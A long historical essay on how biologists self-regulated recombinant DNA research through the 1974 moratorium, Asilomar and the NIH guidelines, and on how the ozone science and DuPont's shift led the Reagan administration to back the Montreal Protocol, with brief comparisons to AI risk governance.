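A gene is a stretch of DNA that holds the instructions for a protein. Many bacteria carry small rings of DNA called plasmids in addition to their main chromosome. To make recombinant DNA, a biologist cuts a plasmid open with an enzyme, inserts a piece of DNA from another species, seals the ring and puts it back into a bacterium. The bacterium then copies the foreign DNA whenever it divides. A bacterium that divides every 20 minutes has about a billion descendants after ten hours, so biologists could make as much of a chosen gene as they wanted. The method also meant that bacteria might be able to make human proteins such as insulin.

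In the early 1970s Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford joined bacterial DNA to DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in newborn laboratory animals. The laboratory planned next to put the result into *Escherichia coli*, the bacterium biologists knew best. Much of the problem was that strains of *E. coli* live in the human gut. When Berg's student Janet Mertz described the plan at a course, one of the teachers, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to say how dangerous he thought it was. Grace recounts that Berg was annoyed and disbelieving, but talked to colleagues and then shelved the experiment.

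Nobody knew whether Pollack was right. Millions of people received SV40 in the 1950s because early polio vaccines contained it by accident. Singer (1977), in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines*, noted that there was no sign it had harmed them. But that did not show what the virus's genes might do inside a bacterium that lives in people. Biologists also imagined gut bacteria that made botulinum toxin or passed on resistance to antibiotics. Allan Campbell of Stanford worried about bacteria with new genes for fixing nitrogen. He thought a catastrophe extremely unlikely, but so bad that it concerned him more than a few thousand extra cancer deaths. These were guesses, and most of the people making them had no training in how infections spread.

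### The halt of 1974

In June 1973, at a small research meeting in New Hampshire, the biochemist Herbert Boyer described a far easier way to join DNA from any two organisms. Berg's experiment had required unusual enzymes and skill, but he later said that the new method put such work within reach of a high school class.

The participants voted overwhelmingly to write to the president of the National Academy of Sciences, and by a smaller majority to make the letter public. The meeting's chairs, Singer and Söll (1973), warned that biologists might eventually create "new kinds of viruses with biological activity of unpredictable nature". They asked the Academy to set up a study committee but did not ask anyone to stop work.

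The Academy put Berg in charge of the committee. In July 1974 he and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists to postpone certain experiments, NIH to set up a committee to write guidelines, and experts from around the world to meet to discuss the risks (Johnson 1982, *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, written for Congress). They wanted scientists to postpone experiments that would give bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and those that would join DNA from animal viruses, including viruses that cause cancer, to DNA that could multiply in bacteria. They asked only for caution with the much larger class of experiments that put ordinary animal DNA into bacteria. They kept the list of experiments to postpone short partly so that their colleagues would accept it.

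Berg later wrote that everyone observed the halt. Nobody inspected the laboratories, so this is hard to prove, but there was little to gain by cheating. A biologist profits from an experiment mainly by publishing it, and publishing would have exposed the breach. (An AI company can sell a model without revealing how it was trained, which is one reason the six-month pause proposed in a 2023 open letter would have been harder to police.) The halt was also brief, since the signatories had already proposed the meeting that would decide whether to end it. They were giving up work of their own too, since they included Berg, Boyer and Boyer's collaborator Stanley Cohen, who led the field.

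### Four days in California

The meeting ran from 24 to 27 February 1975. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, gives a total of 155 participants: 83 from American institutions, 51 from abroad and 21 from the news media. Cobb (2025), in *Money and murder*, puts the number of journalists at 16. Attendance was by invitation, mostly for people who were doing such research or planned to, plus some experts on the hazards. NIH's cancer institute and the National Science Foundation funded the meeting. Berg thought the reporters helped a good deal, because without them it might have looked like a secret meeting whose conclusions everyone else had to live with. Pugwash had kept reporters out, but its participants were not deciding how much risk to impose on people living near their laboratories.

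A sizeable minority of the scientists thought nobody should ever restrict research. Others accepted restrictions in principle but, as Berg, Singer and James Watson all observed, tended to consider their own experiments safe and other people's risky. On the last evening Roger Dworkin, a law professor who had written to Berg asking to speak, explained what might happen to scientists and their universities if the work injured someone. By most accounts this frightened the audience and made them more willing to produce rules the next day.

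The organisers had drafted a statement by then. They expected no consensus, so they meant to present it as their own without a vote, but the participants insisted on voting. They debated it section by section, and a large majority supported it by show of hands. Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, voted against it, as did Cohen and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg.

Cohen later compared the proceedings to a witch hunt and said that people with contrary opinions were afraid to speak. Boyer called the conference a nightmare. If their account is fair, the lopsided vote is weaker evidence of what the participants thought. The organisers also revised the text after the vote, which upset some who had voted for it.

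*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), the final text, called for stricter containment for riskier experiments. It sorted experiments into four levels of risk. The lowest called for little more than laboratory coats and a ban on eating and smoking at the bench. The highest called for air locks, showers on the way out and filtered or incinerated exhaust air. Experiments ruled out for the time being included cloning toxin genes and growing more than ten litres of a culture that could make something harmful.

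The participants' best idea was to breed a weakened strain of *E. coli* that died outside the laboratory, so that a spill would matter much less. Some of them worked on the designs in unscheduled workshops. In effect, the weakened strain was a safer substitute that did most of what the risky method did. It made caution much easier to accept, since biologists could run their experiments as soon as somebody built the strain.

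Enforcement got less attention. The organisers dropped one section of their draft from the published statement because the participants had not discussed it and it mainly concerned American institutions. They sent the Academy a separate outline of possible ways to monitor compliance. Individual scientists were to use the statement as a guide until national bodies produced their own codes.

### How the NIH guidelines worked

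NIH had set up its advisory committee in October 1974, four months before the conference. By July 1976 it had 14 members, all but one of whom worked in biology or medicine. The committee debated three versions of the guidelines in public meetings. NIH's director, Donald Fredrickson, then took the draft to a second committee, which included advisers on law, ethics, consumer affairs and the environment.

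He released the final version on 23 June 1976. In its announcement, NIH (1976) described its task as turning the broad Asilomar recommendations into detailed rules, and pointed out that its rules were stricter. This is better evidence of the scientists' influence than anything in the Pugwash files, because the government body that wrote the rules named the scientists' text as its starting point. Few people outside the field had heard of the technique in 1973. NIH would probably have written guidelines eventually, but it would hardly have had any so soon without the scientists' warning.

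The guidelines assigned each experiment two levels of protection. Physical containment ran from P1, the ordinary good practice of a microbiology laboratory, to P4, an isolated facility of the kind used for the most dangerous germs. Between them, P2 and P3 added safeguards such as safety cabinets and, for stricter containment, lower air pressure than in the rest of the building, so that air leaked in rather than out.

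Biological containment had three levels, EK1 to EK3. EK1 used K-12, a standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* that does not normally settle in the human gut. EK2 used a weakened version of K-12, and laboratory tests had to show that the inserted DNA almost never survived outside special conditions. For EK3, tests in animals, including humans or other primates, also had to confirm this.

Suppose a biologist wants to find a particular gene in a chicken. She breaks up all the bird's DNA and puts the fragments into bacteria at random, which biologists call a shotgun experiment. She cannot know what each fragment does, so the guidelines require P3 and EK2. If she first purifies the piece she wants to 99 per cent and shows that it contains no harmful genes, she can drop one step on either scale, to P2 with EK2 or P3 with EK1. If she instead isolates a single line of bacteria from a shotgun experiment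 and shows that its chicken DNA is harmless, she can continue with that line at P2 and EK1.

For shotgun experiments in *E. coli*, the requirements were stricter the more closely the DNA's source was related to humans, mainly because primate tissue may harbour viruses that infect people.

| Source of the DNA | Required containment |
|---|---|
| Primates | P3 with EK3, or P4 with EK2 |
| Other mammals and birds | P3 with EK2 |
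| Cold-blooded vertebrates | P2 with EK2 |
| Plants | P2 with EK1 |
| Harmless bacteria that already swap genes with *E. coli* | P1 with EK1 |

Embryonic tissue and species that make toxins had separate requirements. Singer reported that nobody had submitted an EK3 host for approval by January 1977, so anyone who wanted to work with adult primate DNA in this way needed one of the few P4 facilities. The guidelines also banned some experiments, including any deliberate release of a recombinant organism into the environment.

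### Why laboratories complied

A scientist applying to NIH for funding had to estimate the hazard of the proposed work, describe the containment, and include a certificate that the facilities existed. Her university had to set up a biohazard committee to check the facilities. NIH's reviewers then judged the safety plan along with the science. NIH sent the guidelines to about 25,000 grantees and contractors, and by January 1977 the National Science Foundation, NASA, the Defense Department and the federal energy research agency had said they would apply them too. The guidelines were not law, but an agency could enforce them on anyone it funded, and most academic biologists could not work without that funding.

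The 1974 halt, which NIH did not enforce, depended more on reputation than on money. Grace cites the astronomer Martin Rees, who suspects that the small size of the field made a voluntary consensus easier, and that fiercer competition and commercial pressure would make one harder today. Peer pressure was enough to keep biologists from a short list of experiments for a few months. It would probably not have kept hundreds of laboratories filling in forms for years, especially as the fear wore off.

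Companies were largely outside the system. Boyer had co-founded one of the first, Genentech, in April 1976, two months before the guidelines came out. A firm that took no federal money could ignore them, though Johnson reported that most decided to comply. David Baltimore, one of the Asilomar organisers, told Grace that everyone in industry obeyed every recommendation. He may be right, since companies had money for safety equipment and good reason to avoid an accident, but he was speaking from memory rather than citing inspections. A Senate bill of January 1980 would have required companies to tell the government what they were doing, but Congress did not act on it.

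### Cambridge and Congress

The first serious challenge from outside the profession came from the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts. Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory in the city, and some of its own biologists objected. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who often clashed with Harvard, held public hearings in the summer of 1976. In July the council called for a three-month halt to all P3 and P4 recombinant DNA work in the city, and it later extended the halt. It also appointed a review board of residents, most of them not scientists, to study the question.

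The board listened to both sides for months. In January 1977 it recommended that the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines with some extra safeguards, and the council made this a city ordinance the next month. Many scientists had dreaded what laypeople would do with the issue, but the board of laypeople reached much the same conclusion as the experts, though it took longer than Harvard wanted. The ordinance also made the rules binding on everyone in the city, including companies, which NIH could not do.

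Several states and local governments passed rules, and in 1977 Congress seemed likely to do the same. Four of its committees held extensive hearings. Some bills would have stopped all recombinant DNA research until someone had assessed the risk, while others would have licensed laboratories and researchers. Two bills, S. 1217 in the Senate and H.R. 11192 in the House, got through committee, but neither reached a floor vote.

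Berg thinks politicians lost interest in banning the research once it promised commercial products. Biologists also lobbied hard against the bills, and by 1978 many experts believed they had overestimated the danger. These causes are difficult to separate because they all arose within about two years.

Self-regulation probably helped the biologists escape legislation, because Congress could point to guidelines that already existed. But the dates complicate the usual account, which treats self-regulation as the reason no law passed. The most threatening bills came in 1977, two years after Asilomar and a year after the guidelines, and the scientists' own publicity had helped to alarm the legislators. If a dangerous organism had escaped that year, the guidelines would probably not have been enough to stop a law.

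### The rules loosen

The Asilomar participants had expected to start with strict rules and relax them later. NIH eased the guidelines in December 1978 and created a procedure for changing them again. It also added 14 people to its advisory committee, six of them not biologists. Further changes in January and November 1980 lowered the containment levels for many experiments. In July 1981, five years after the guidelines appeared, NIH exempted research with *E. coli* K-12, the strain that about 80 per cent of all studies used.

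In April 1981 Baltimore and Campbell, the biologist who had worried about nitrogen-fixing bacteria, proposed going further by turning the guidelines into a voluntary code with no penalties. A working group disagreed, and in February 1982 the advisory committee voted 17 to 3 to keep the guidelines mandatory for institutions that NIH funded. Talbot (1983) still described the risks as hypothetical in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*.

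Relaxing the rules was a success if, as biologists now widely believe, the danger was never there. But that would not show how well the precautions would have worked against a real danger. A main argument for the weakened bacteria was that they could not survive in the wild, but they proved hardier than their makers thought. Grace illustrates the problem with an organism that escapes about once a month. Safety rules that halve the chance of escape would halve the harm if the organism causes stomach aches, but would delay the end by only about a month if it destroys civilisation. Rules like those of 1976 are well suited to accidents that society can survive and learn from, but some AI scientists fear one that it would not survive.

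### Weapons and ethics stay off the agenda

Baltimore told the participants at the opening session that they would not discuss the genetic engineering of people or the use of the technique for weapons. Berg later explained that they felt they had no control over germ warfare, and that it seemed better to concentrate on the immediate problem than to take on every ethical dilemma the technology might raise. Both he and Baltimore believe the meeting would have failed otherwise. One working group nevertheless wrote a warning about military uses and recommended a treaty to ban them.

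The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already prohibited the development of biological weapons, and the NIH committee relied on it in June 1982 when deciding not to add its own ban on using recombinant DNA to make them. But the convention did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union had signed it and, at about the time of Berg's letter, set up a secret weapons programme behind a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Its scientists later made disease-causing bacteria that resisted antibiotics, work that Berg and his colleagues had asked everyone to postpone. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after one of its directors defected in 1989.

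A different agenda at Asilomar would hardly have changed this. Soviet scientists attended the meeting, but they could not have stopped a military programme that their government had ordered. The Soviet case shows the limits of the biologists' method, which worked on people who wanted to publish, needed grants and cared what their colleagues thought. Military laboratories had their own money and did not publish, so the 1974 halt gave them no reason to stop.

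### Responsibility or self-protection?

In a 2008 essay, Berg argued that scientists earned public trust by raising the alarm about their own work and accepting a halt and strict rules. He thought they would not have had that trust if somebody else had exposed the danger. Grace, who wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute with AI in mind, is more guarded but still admires that informal pressure stopped promising research and that leading scientists took an improbable and unproven risk seriously. She adds that the rules were useful whether or not the risk was real, because scientists from other fields had been pouring into molecular biology with little idea of how to handle microbes safely, and the rules forced them to learn.

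She notes one large difference from AI. The biologists were dealing with experiments they could do that month, while AI researchers in 2015 were mostly preparing for dangers at least fifteen years away. That contrast is much weaker now than when she wrote, and her remark that AI researchers rarely led the efforts on AI risk is also much less true.

Critics think the biologists were mainly defending their freedom to run their own affairs. Sheldon Krimsky, who sat on the Cambridge review board and later wrote a history of the controversy, complained that the Asilomar participants considered only the experiments they wanted to do and took no account of commercial uses or misuse. One working group disagreed with the recommendations, and the organisers would not publish its view at length. Krimsky suspected they feared that visible disagreement would invite others to take over.

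The historian Susan Wright argued in *Molecular Politics* (1994) that scientists formed their new consensus about low risk in a few closed meetings between 1976 and 1978, while Congress was considering its bills. The participants focused on whether the K-12 strain could start an epidemic and concluded that it could not. They then treated this conclusion as if it showed that the whole field was safe, though some of them still had doubts about other hazards. The decades without a known disaster suggest that they were right about the danger, but that does not justify the procedure, since a group with the same incentives could have reached the same verdict about something unsafe.

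Benjamin Hurlbut, a historian of science at Arizona State University, argued in 2025 that Asilomar's lasting legacy is the idea that scientists should decide for themselves which risks deserve attention and then reassure everybody else. He thinks this may quiet the public for a while but breeds distrust later. Public interest groups took no part in the 1975 meeting, according to InsideHook's *Revisiting the Conference That Shaped Genetic Engineering*.

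The two sides partly agree about motives. People who attended say they wanted to avoid regulation by outsiders. Berg's defenders reply that the scientists' rules were better informed than a law would have been, and easier to change when the fears faded. Both claims are plausible, but Cambridge is awkward for the defenders, because a group of ordinary residents there studied the question, let the research continue and applied the rules to companies too. The critics have a harder time explaining why biologists who only wanted autonomy would have stopped their own experiments before anyone else had noticed a problem. Most of the biologists probably wanted both safety and autonomy, and in 1975 the same rules served both purposes. If the evidence had pointed towards giving up the technique, they would have had to choose between the two, and the record doesn't show which they would have chosen.

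In February 2025 some 300 people met at Asilomar for the fiftieth anniversary. This time the programme included biological weapons, along with AI and engineered organisms meant for use outside the laboratory. Berg, who died in 2023, doubted in 2008 that anyone could repeat what he and his colleagues had done. He believed that publicly funded scientists had to find common cause with the public before commercial interests became involved, and in 1975 a few companies had only just begun sending people to listen.

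## How did ozone scientists and their allies win over a deregulating US government?

Companies made the chemicals that harmed the ozone layer and millions of households bought them, so the chemists who warned of the danger could not remove it by stopping their own experiments, as the biologists had in 1974. The chemists needed governments to restrict a useful product, and from 1981 the most important of those governments was Ronald Reagan's, which had promised business fewer rules. Yet in June 1987 Reagan approved a tougher negotiating position than the European Community, Japan or the Soviet Union wanted. Scientific evidence helped bring this about, though it was less certain in 1987 than many people now remember.

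### How a spray can damages the stratosphere

Researchers at General Motors developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as coolants in the 1920s, and the chemical company DuPont sold them under the name Freon. Unlike the coolants they replaced, they were not flammable or toxic. Manufacturers later used them in spray cans, insulating foam and cleaning fluids for electronics. CFCs hardly react with anything, so nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down. Over the years they drift up into the stratosphere, which begins about ten kilometres up, and strong ultraviolet light there splits off their chlorine atoms.

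A molecule of ozone consists of three oxygen atoms. A free chlorine atom takes one of them and becomes chlorine monoxide, leaving ordinary oxygen behind. The chlorine monoxide then meets a single oxygen atom and gives up the one it took:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The reaction leaves the chlorine atom unchanged, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules before another reaction locks it into a harmless compound. Sunlight constantly makes new ozone, so chlorine thins the layer rather than destroying it permanently. A thinner layer lets more ultraviolet light reach the ground, where it causes skin cancer and cataracts and damages crops.

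### The boycott and the aerosol ban

Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, at the University of California at Irvine, built on earlier work when they found in 1974 that CFCs could destroy ozone. Around 1970, Paul Crutzen and Harold Johnston had warned that nitrogen oxides, including those from a planned fleet of supersonic aircraft, might deplete ozone. James Lovelock had measured CFCs in the air and concluded that nearly all the CFCs ever released were still there, and Molina and Rowland asked where they would end up.

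The two chemists publicised their findings at a press conference with the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), the environmental group that later put seismometers in Kazakhstan. They warned that a 10 per cent loss of ozone could cause as many as 80,000 more skin cancers a year in the United States, and they called for a boycott and a ban of CFC sprays. *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018) describes the aerosol industry's response as vicious. Manufacturers bought full-page newspaper advertisements questioning the science, and a trade magazine suggested that the chemists were Soviet agents.

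DuPont, the largest CFC producer, was more careful. In 1972 it had invited other manufacturers to study what happened to the gases, and the group they formed eventually spent at least $20 million on research. In 1975 DuPont promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat to health. Meanwhile it asked Congress to wait two or three years, and warned that industries connected with CFCs employed more than 200,000 Americans, according to Maxwell and Briscoe's *There's Money in the Air* (1997).

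Americans cut their purchases of aerosol sprays by more than half before the federal government acted. In June 1975 the maker of Johnson Wax announced that it would stop using CFC propellants. Oregon banned them. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein 2007) suggests that people acted because they could easily picture skin cancer and do without spray cans. The replacements were also cheaper. In 1977 Congress gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) power to regulate any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to harm the ozone layer and thereby endanger health, a standard that did not require proof of harm. The next year federal agencies banned CFCs in nonessential aerosols.

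Consumers and legislators acted on the 1974 warning before anyone had observed any loss of ozone. They had no other reason to change their deodorant or ban CFC aerosols, so the warning does very well on the measure of leverage used for Pugwash and Asilomar. But this first success was also the easiest, because the United States accounted for nearly half of the world's use of CFCs, and aerosols were easier to give up than refrigerators and air conditioners. Most of Europe refused to follow, and American producers lost an estimated 20 per cent of the world market.

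### The danger appears to shrink

In 1980 the EPA proposed to extend its rules on CFCs from aerosols to other uses. The National Academy of Sciences had predicted an eventual ozone loss of 16 per cent. DuPont and other companies set up a lobby, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, to resist the proposal. Their case grew stronger in the early 1980s, when new Academy reports lowered the predicted loss to between 2 and 4 per cent. Chemists calculated the loss from the speeds of many reactions, and new laboratory measurements had revised the estimates of some of those speeds.

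Reagan appointed Anne Gorsuch to run the EPA in 1981, and she did not pursue the 1980 proposal. In 1982 American delegates told foreign negotiators that the United States would not have banned aerosols if it had known in 1977 what it knew now. DuPont stopped paying for research on substitutes. Ideology explains part of this inaction, but even an official who favored regulation might have waited, because the best available estimate of ozone loss had just fallen by three quarters or more.

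Gorsuch resigned in March 1983 after a fight with Congress over toxic waste. William Ruckelshaus, who had been the EPA's first head, replaced her, and that year the United States began to support a worldwide ban on CFC aerosols. Sunstein points out that this cost the United States little, since American firms had already stopped making the aerosols and European firms would bear the expense. The Europeans saw this too and refused, and the talks stayed deadlocked through 1984.

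The NRDC also sued the EPA in 1984, arguing that the agency had in effect already judged CFCs dangerous in 1980 and that the Clean Air Act therefore obliged it to regulate them. A settlement required the agency to decide by 1987 whether to do so. The lawsuit did not itself produce a rule, but it meant that American companies could no longer count on carrying on as before if the international talks failed. They might instead face strict rules at home while their foreign competitors faced none.

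In March 1985, governments adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer. It committed them to cooperate in research and exchange information but did not require any cuts. CFCs appeared only in an annex listing substances that might affect the ozone layer. The diplomats in Vienna did not know that the Antarctic ozone hole existed, although many later accounts treat the convention as a response to it.

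### The hole and the assessment

Two months later Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone above their station in the southern spring had fallen by about 40 per cent since 1957. Shigeru Chubachi had already published low readings from a Japanese station in 1984, and a NASA satellite had also recorded low ozone. Andersen, Sherman and colleagues explain that the scientists most involved in ozone policy had not expected a hole over Antarctica and were not following reports from there closely.

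Farman confidently and publicly blamed CFCs for the ozone loss, but he had no proof. The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024) nevertheless describes the British paper as finding that CFCs were to blame. The reactions that Molina and Rowland had described need single oxygen atoms, which are scarce in the lower stratosphere over the pole, so their theory did not predict such a loss. Some scientists thought that unusual winds or the solar cycle had caused it. In 1986 Susan Solomon and colleagues proposed an explanation that nobody had yet tested over Antarctica. They suggested that clouds of ice particles form in the extreme cold of the polar winter, and that chlorine escapes from its harmless compounds on the particles' surfaces. When the sun returns in spring, the freed chlorine would destroy ozone quickly.

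In 1986, NASA, the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and other agencies published a scientific assessment by about 150 scientists from eleven countries, who concluded that continued growth in CFCs would produce large losses of ozone worldwide. The reassuring estimates of the early 1980s had mostly assumed that emissions would stay level, so the new conclusion contradicted them less than it might seem. At 3 per cent annual growth, emissions would double in about 24 years and reach nearly five times their 1986 level by 2040. Total emissions held steady from 1975 to 1984 and then rose quickly until 1987, as Andersen, Rockström and colleagues show in *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path*.

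Historians disagree about whether the Antarctic ozone hole or the scientific assessment mattered more. Maxwell and Briscoe call the hole "a political trigger even if it was not a scientific one", since the public could picture a hole far more easily than a declining trend. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later insisted that in the formal talks negotiators had relied on the global models and set the hole aside because nobody could explain it. Both accounts can be right, because a delegate could use the assessment to argue for cuts without mentioning the hole, while his minister at home had read about the hole in the newspapers.

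### Why DuPont wanted a treaty

In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, ran the atmospheric models with rising CFC production and found significant ozone loss in nearly every case. They advised the company to support a limit at existing levels. The Alliance announced a policy change that September, and DuPont publicly followed, though it still denied that CFCs posed any immediate hazard. Falkner (2005) writes in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* that DuPont had single-handedly broken the industry's united front.

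DuPont later said it had simply followed the science, but its accounts suggest a second motive. The industry had had too many factories and too few customers since the aerosol ban, and the inflation-adjusted price of CFCs had not risen in more than a decade. Substitutes would be harder to make, so few firms could compete, and DuPont expected to sell them for five to ten times as much. But customers would not pay that while they could still buy CFCs. *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, quotes a DuPont manager as saying that "you make money at the beginning and the end of a life cycle".

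Companies that bought CFCs could absorb the higher price of substitutes because CFCs were a tiny part of the cost of their products. In 1987 a kilogram of CFCs cost between $1.30 and $1.75. If a refrigerator contained one kilogram in its coolant and foam, at $1.50, a substitute at ten times the price would add $13.50 to a machine that sold for several hundred dollars. Appliance makers feared having to scrap equipment early, which a gradual timetable let them avoid.

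DuPont had strong reasons to want these limits in a treaty rather than an American law. It had learned from the aerosol ban that it would lose customers to foreign rivals under a national rule. By 1986, Steed and the director of the Alliance also believed, partly because of the NRDC's lawsuit, that strict domestic rules were coming unless industry acted first. A treaty would be slower, because the Europeans would weaken it, and it would create a market for substitutes everywhere at once. DuPont wanted 20 to 30 years for the change, while the EPA wanted ten.

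DuPont had not secretly perfected its CFC substitutes, though European producers suspected it had. The company spent about $70 million looking for substitutes in the late 1970s, gave up, and revived the work only in 1986. It knew which compounds were promising, but in 1988 the industry did not expect to sell the main one for refrigerators before 1993. DuPont's CFC patents had expired in the 1940s, according to Smith's chronology in *Ethics of Du Pont's CFC Strategy 1975–1995* (1998), contrary to the popular story that they were about to run out. Smith also finds no change of management that could explain the new strategy.

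Betting on substitutes in 1986 was therefore reasonable for a company with good chemists. That bet was enough to divide the industry, and opponents of regulation in Washington lost their most powerful ally.

### Hats and sunglasses

Formal negotiations on cuts began in December 1986. The State Department and the EPA, now under Lee Thomas, wanted a freeze followed by reductions of as much as 95 per cent. Benedick had persuaded officials at various agencies to approve this position but had not obtained cabinet approval, and several departments now objected to a position they felt they had never agreed to. In February 1987 Paul Gigot, a journalist working temporarily at the White House, complained that the administration risked allying itself with Germany's Green Party, and asked whether the administration had ever decided that the science justified such cuts.

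Opponents of ozone regulation had trouble offering an alternative. The Los Angeles Times' *Suggests Wearing Hats, Sunscreen Instead of Saving Ozone Layer* reported on 30 May 1987 that Interior Secretary Donald Hodel, the most prominent opponent, had suggested in a cabinet committee that the government might instead encourage people to wear hats, sunglasses and sun cream. Environmentalists pointed out that fish and crops could not wear sunglasses. TIME's *Don Hodel's Ray-Ban Plan* reported that other administration officials also criticized the idea, and that Hodel retreated by calling it only one of several options.

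Internal papers from those weeks show how serious the fight was. On 12 May, a White House official mentioned "somewhat differing positions" among the agencies (Bledsoe, 1987, *Ozone Layer Protocol Negotiations*). By 9 June, another paper described "deep agency divisions" (Benedick, 1987, *Domestic Policy Council Meeting on Protocol to Control Ozone-Depleting Chemicals*). Secretary of State George Shultz warned Attorney General Edwin Meese, who chaired the committee, in a letter that a retreat would embarrass the country abroad and could lead to regulation of American firms alone. He asked Meese to take the matter to the president at once. Meese replied that everyone in the cabinet should have a say.

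Congress made delay riskier when the Senate voted 80 to 2 for a resolution asking Reagan to seek an immediate freeze on the chemicals, an automatic cut of at least half, and eventually their virtual elimination. Reagan met the committee on 18 June and wrote in his diary that evening, "Right now I don't have the answers." By 24 June he had initialled his choices on the Domestic Policy Council's options memorandum.

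Everyone on the committee supported a freeze at 1986 levels. Most departments also accepted a cut of 20 per cent about four years after the treaty took effect. They disagreed about a further cut of 30 per cent. The EPA and the State Department wanted it to happen automatically unless two thirds of the treaty's members voted to stop it. Six other agencies wanted it only if a majority voted for it, and three, including Interior, did not want to schedule it at all. Reagan chose the automatic cut, which only two agencies had supported. He also refused to demand credit for the 1978 aerosol ban, because the State Department was sure the demand would wreck the talks.

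Nobody has found a document that explains Reagan's choice. Benedick credited Shultz's work behind the scenes. The National Security Archive also points to the report of Reagan's economic advisers and to the weakness of the conservatives in June 1987, when daily hearings on the Iran-Contra scandal filled the news. Surgeons had removed skin cancers from Reagan in 1985 and 1987, and some scholars think this affected him. The options memorandum gives a more ordinary reason, warning that without a treaty, Congress and the courts might force the United States to make cuts alone, which would hurt American business without saving the ozone layer. A president who disliked regulation had good reason to prefer a treaty. The White House deliberately did not publicise the decision.

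The Reagan administration was divided over ozone regulation, not uniformly hostile to it. Opponents controlled more departments, but supporters ran the negotiations and had written the draft that others had to argue against. The scientists did not have to persuade the whole government, because they had allies inside it who could take a case to the president. Those allies knew that the Senate and a federal court were also pushing for regulation.

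### Twenty-one billion dollars against trillions

Reagan's Council of Economic Advisers was an unlikely supporter. *Stratospheric Ozone* (1987), its talking points for the 18 June meeting, recalls that the council had been "initially skeptical" and compares environmentalists to the boy who cried wolf. But in May the council had calculated that a freeze and a 20 per cent cut would prevent about 992,900 American deaths, with benefits exceeding costs by about 100 to 1. The further 30 per cent cut would prevent another 78,700 deaths, only 7 per cent of the total, so the cabinet fought hardest over the part of the treaty that mattered least by this reckoning. That cut mattered more to the chemical market, because it signalled to buyers that CFCs had no future.

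The EPA produced its own estimates, which Sunstein takes from the economist Scott Barrett's 2005 book *Environment and Statecraft*. Monetary figures are in billions of 1985 dollars.

| | No controls | US cuts alone | All countries join |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to the US | 0 | 21 | 21 |
| Benefit to the US | 0 | 1,373 | 3,575 |
| Net benefit | 0 | 1,352 | 3,554 |
| Ozone loss by 2050 | 15.7% | 10.4% | 1.9% |
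| Ozone loss by 2100 | 50% | 49% | 1.2% |

If these figures are right, the United States would have gained 65 times what it spent even if every other country had ignored the treaty. US cuts alone would have barely changed the ozone layer of 2100, because other countries' emissions would have made up for them by then, but delaying the damage would have prevented many cancers over several generations.

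The United States therefore had no reason to cheat on the cuts, which would have benefited it more than they cost even if it had acted alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does best by letting the other make the sacrifice, and both end up worse off. Sunstein argues that this difference is the main reason the United States led on ozone but rejected the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, which American officials believed would cost the country far more than it gained. A treaty on ozone was still worth having because it nearly tripled the American benefit and reassured countries for which the balance of costs and benefits was less favourable, including poorer ones that needed help with the cost.

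The trillions of dollars in estimated benefits depend on forecasts that run to 2165. The EPA expected more than five million American skin cancer deaths by then without controls, but only about 200,000 if CFCs were cut by half. Sceptics in the administration objected that medicine and people's habits would change over 180 years, which is plausible. The estimate also depends heavily on the discount rate, which economists use to reduce the value of future benefits. At 2 per cent a year, a benefit worth $1 million in 2100 counts for about $107,000 in 1987. At 5 per cent it counts for about $4,000. The EPA used a fairly low rate. DeCanio (2003), in *Economic Analysis, Environmental Policy, and Intergenerational Justice in the Reagan Administration*, recalls that officials knew they were making ethical choices about risk and future generations as well as technical ones.

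Sunstein also draws on a 1997 Canadian study that stops at 2060 and gives a more modest result. It estimated worldwide costs of $235 billion and benefits of about $1.13 trillion, a ratio of nearly five to one, and counted 333,500 avoided skin cancer deaths. The largest single benefit was avoided damage to fisheries, farming and materials, which wearing hats would not have prevented. The study's methods differ too much from the EPA's for an exact comparison, but the treaty's benefits far exceed its costs in both. The benefits in the EPA's table would have to be overstated about 170-fold for the treaty to show a loss.

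Daniel Magraw, replying to Sunstein in the 2008 reprint of *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, objects that cost-benefit analysis is unreliable and that Sunstein plays down the differences between ozone and climate. The economic advisers' study also came too late to have created the American position, since the delegation was already asking for cuts of 95 per cent in the winter of 1986–87, months before the advisers finished it. Their numbers did help to save that position in the cabinet, where opponents had expected the economists to be on their side.

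### The proof arrives after the signature

In Montreal in September 1987, the Americans and Europeans settled roughly halfway between a 95 per cent cut in CFCs and a freeze. On 16 September, 24 countries and the European Commission signed a treaty to halve CFC production and use by 1998 and, from 1992, to freeze production and use of halons, related gases used in fire extinguishers.

While the diplomats were finishing the Montreal Protocol, NASA was flying research aircraft through the Antarctic hole from southern Chile. Where ozone was disappearing, the scientists found high levels of chlorine monoxide, which forms when chlorine takes an oxygen atom from ozone. It was the best evidence yet that CFCs caused the hole, and the scientists announced it about two weeks after the signing.

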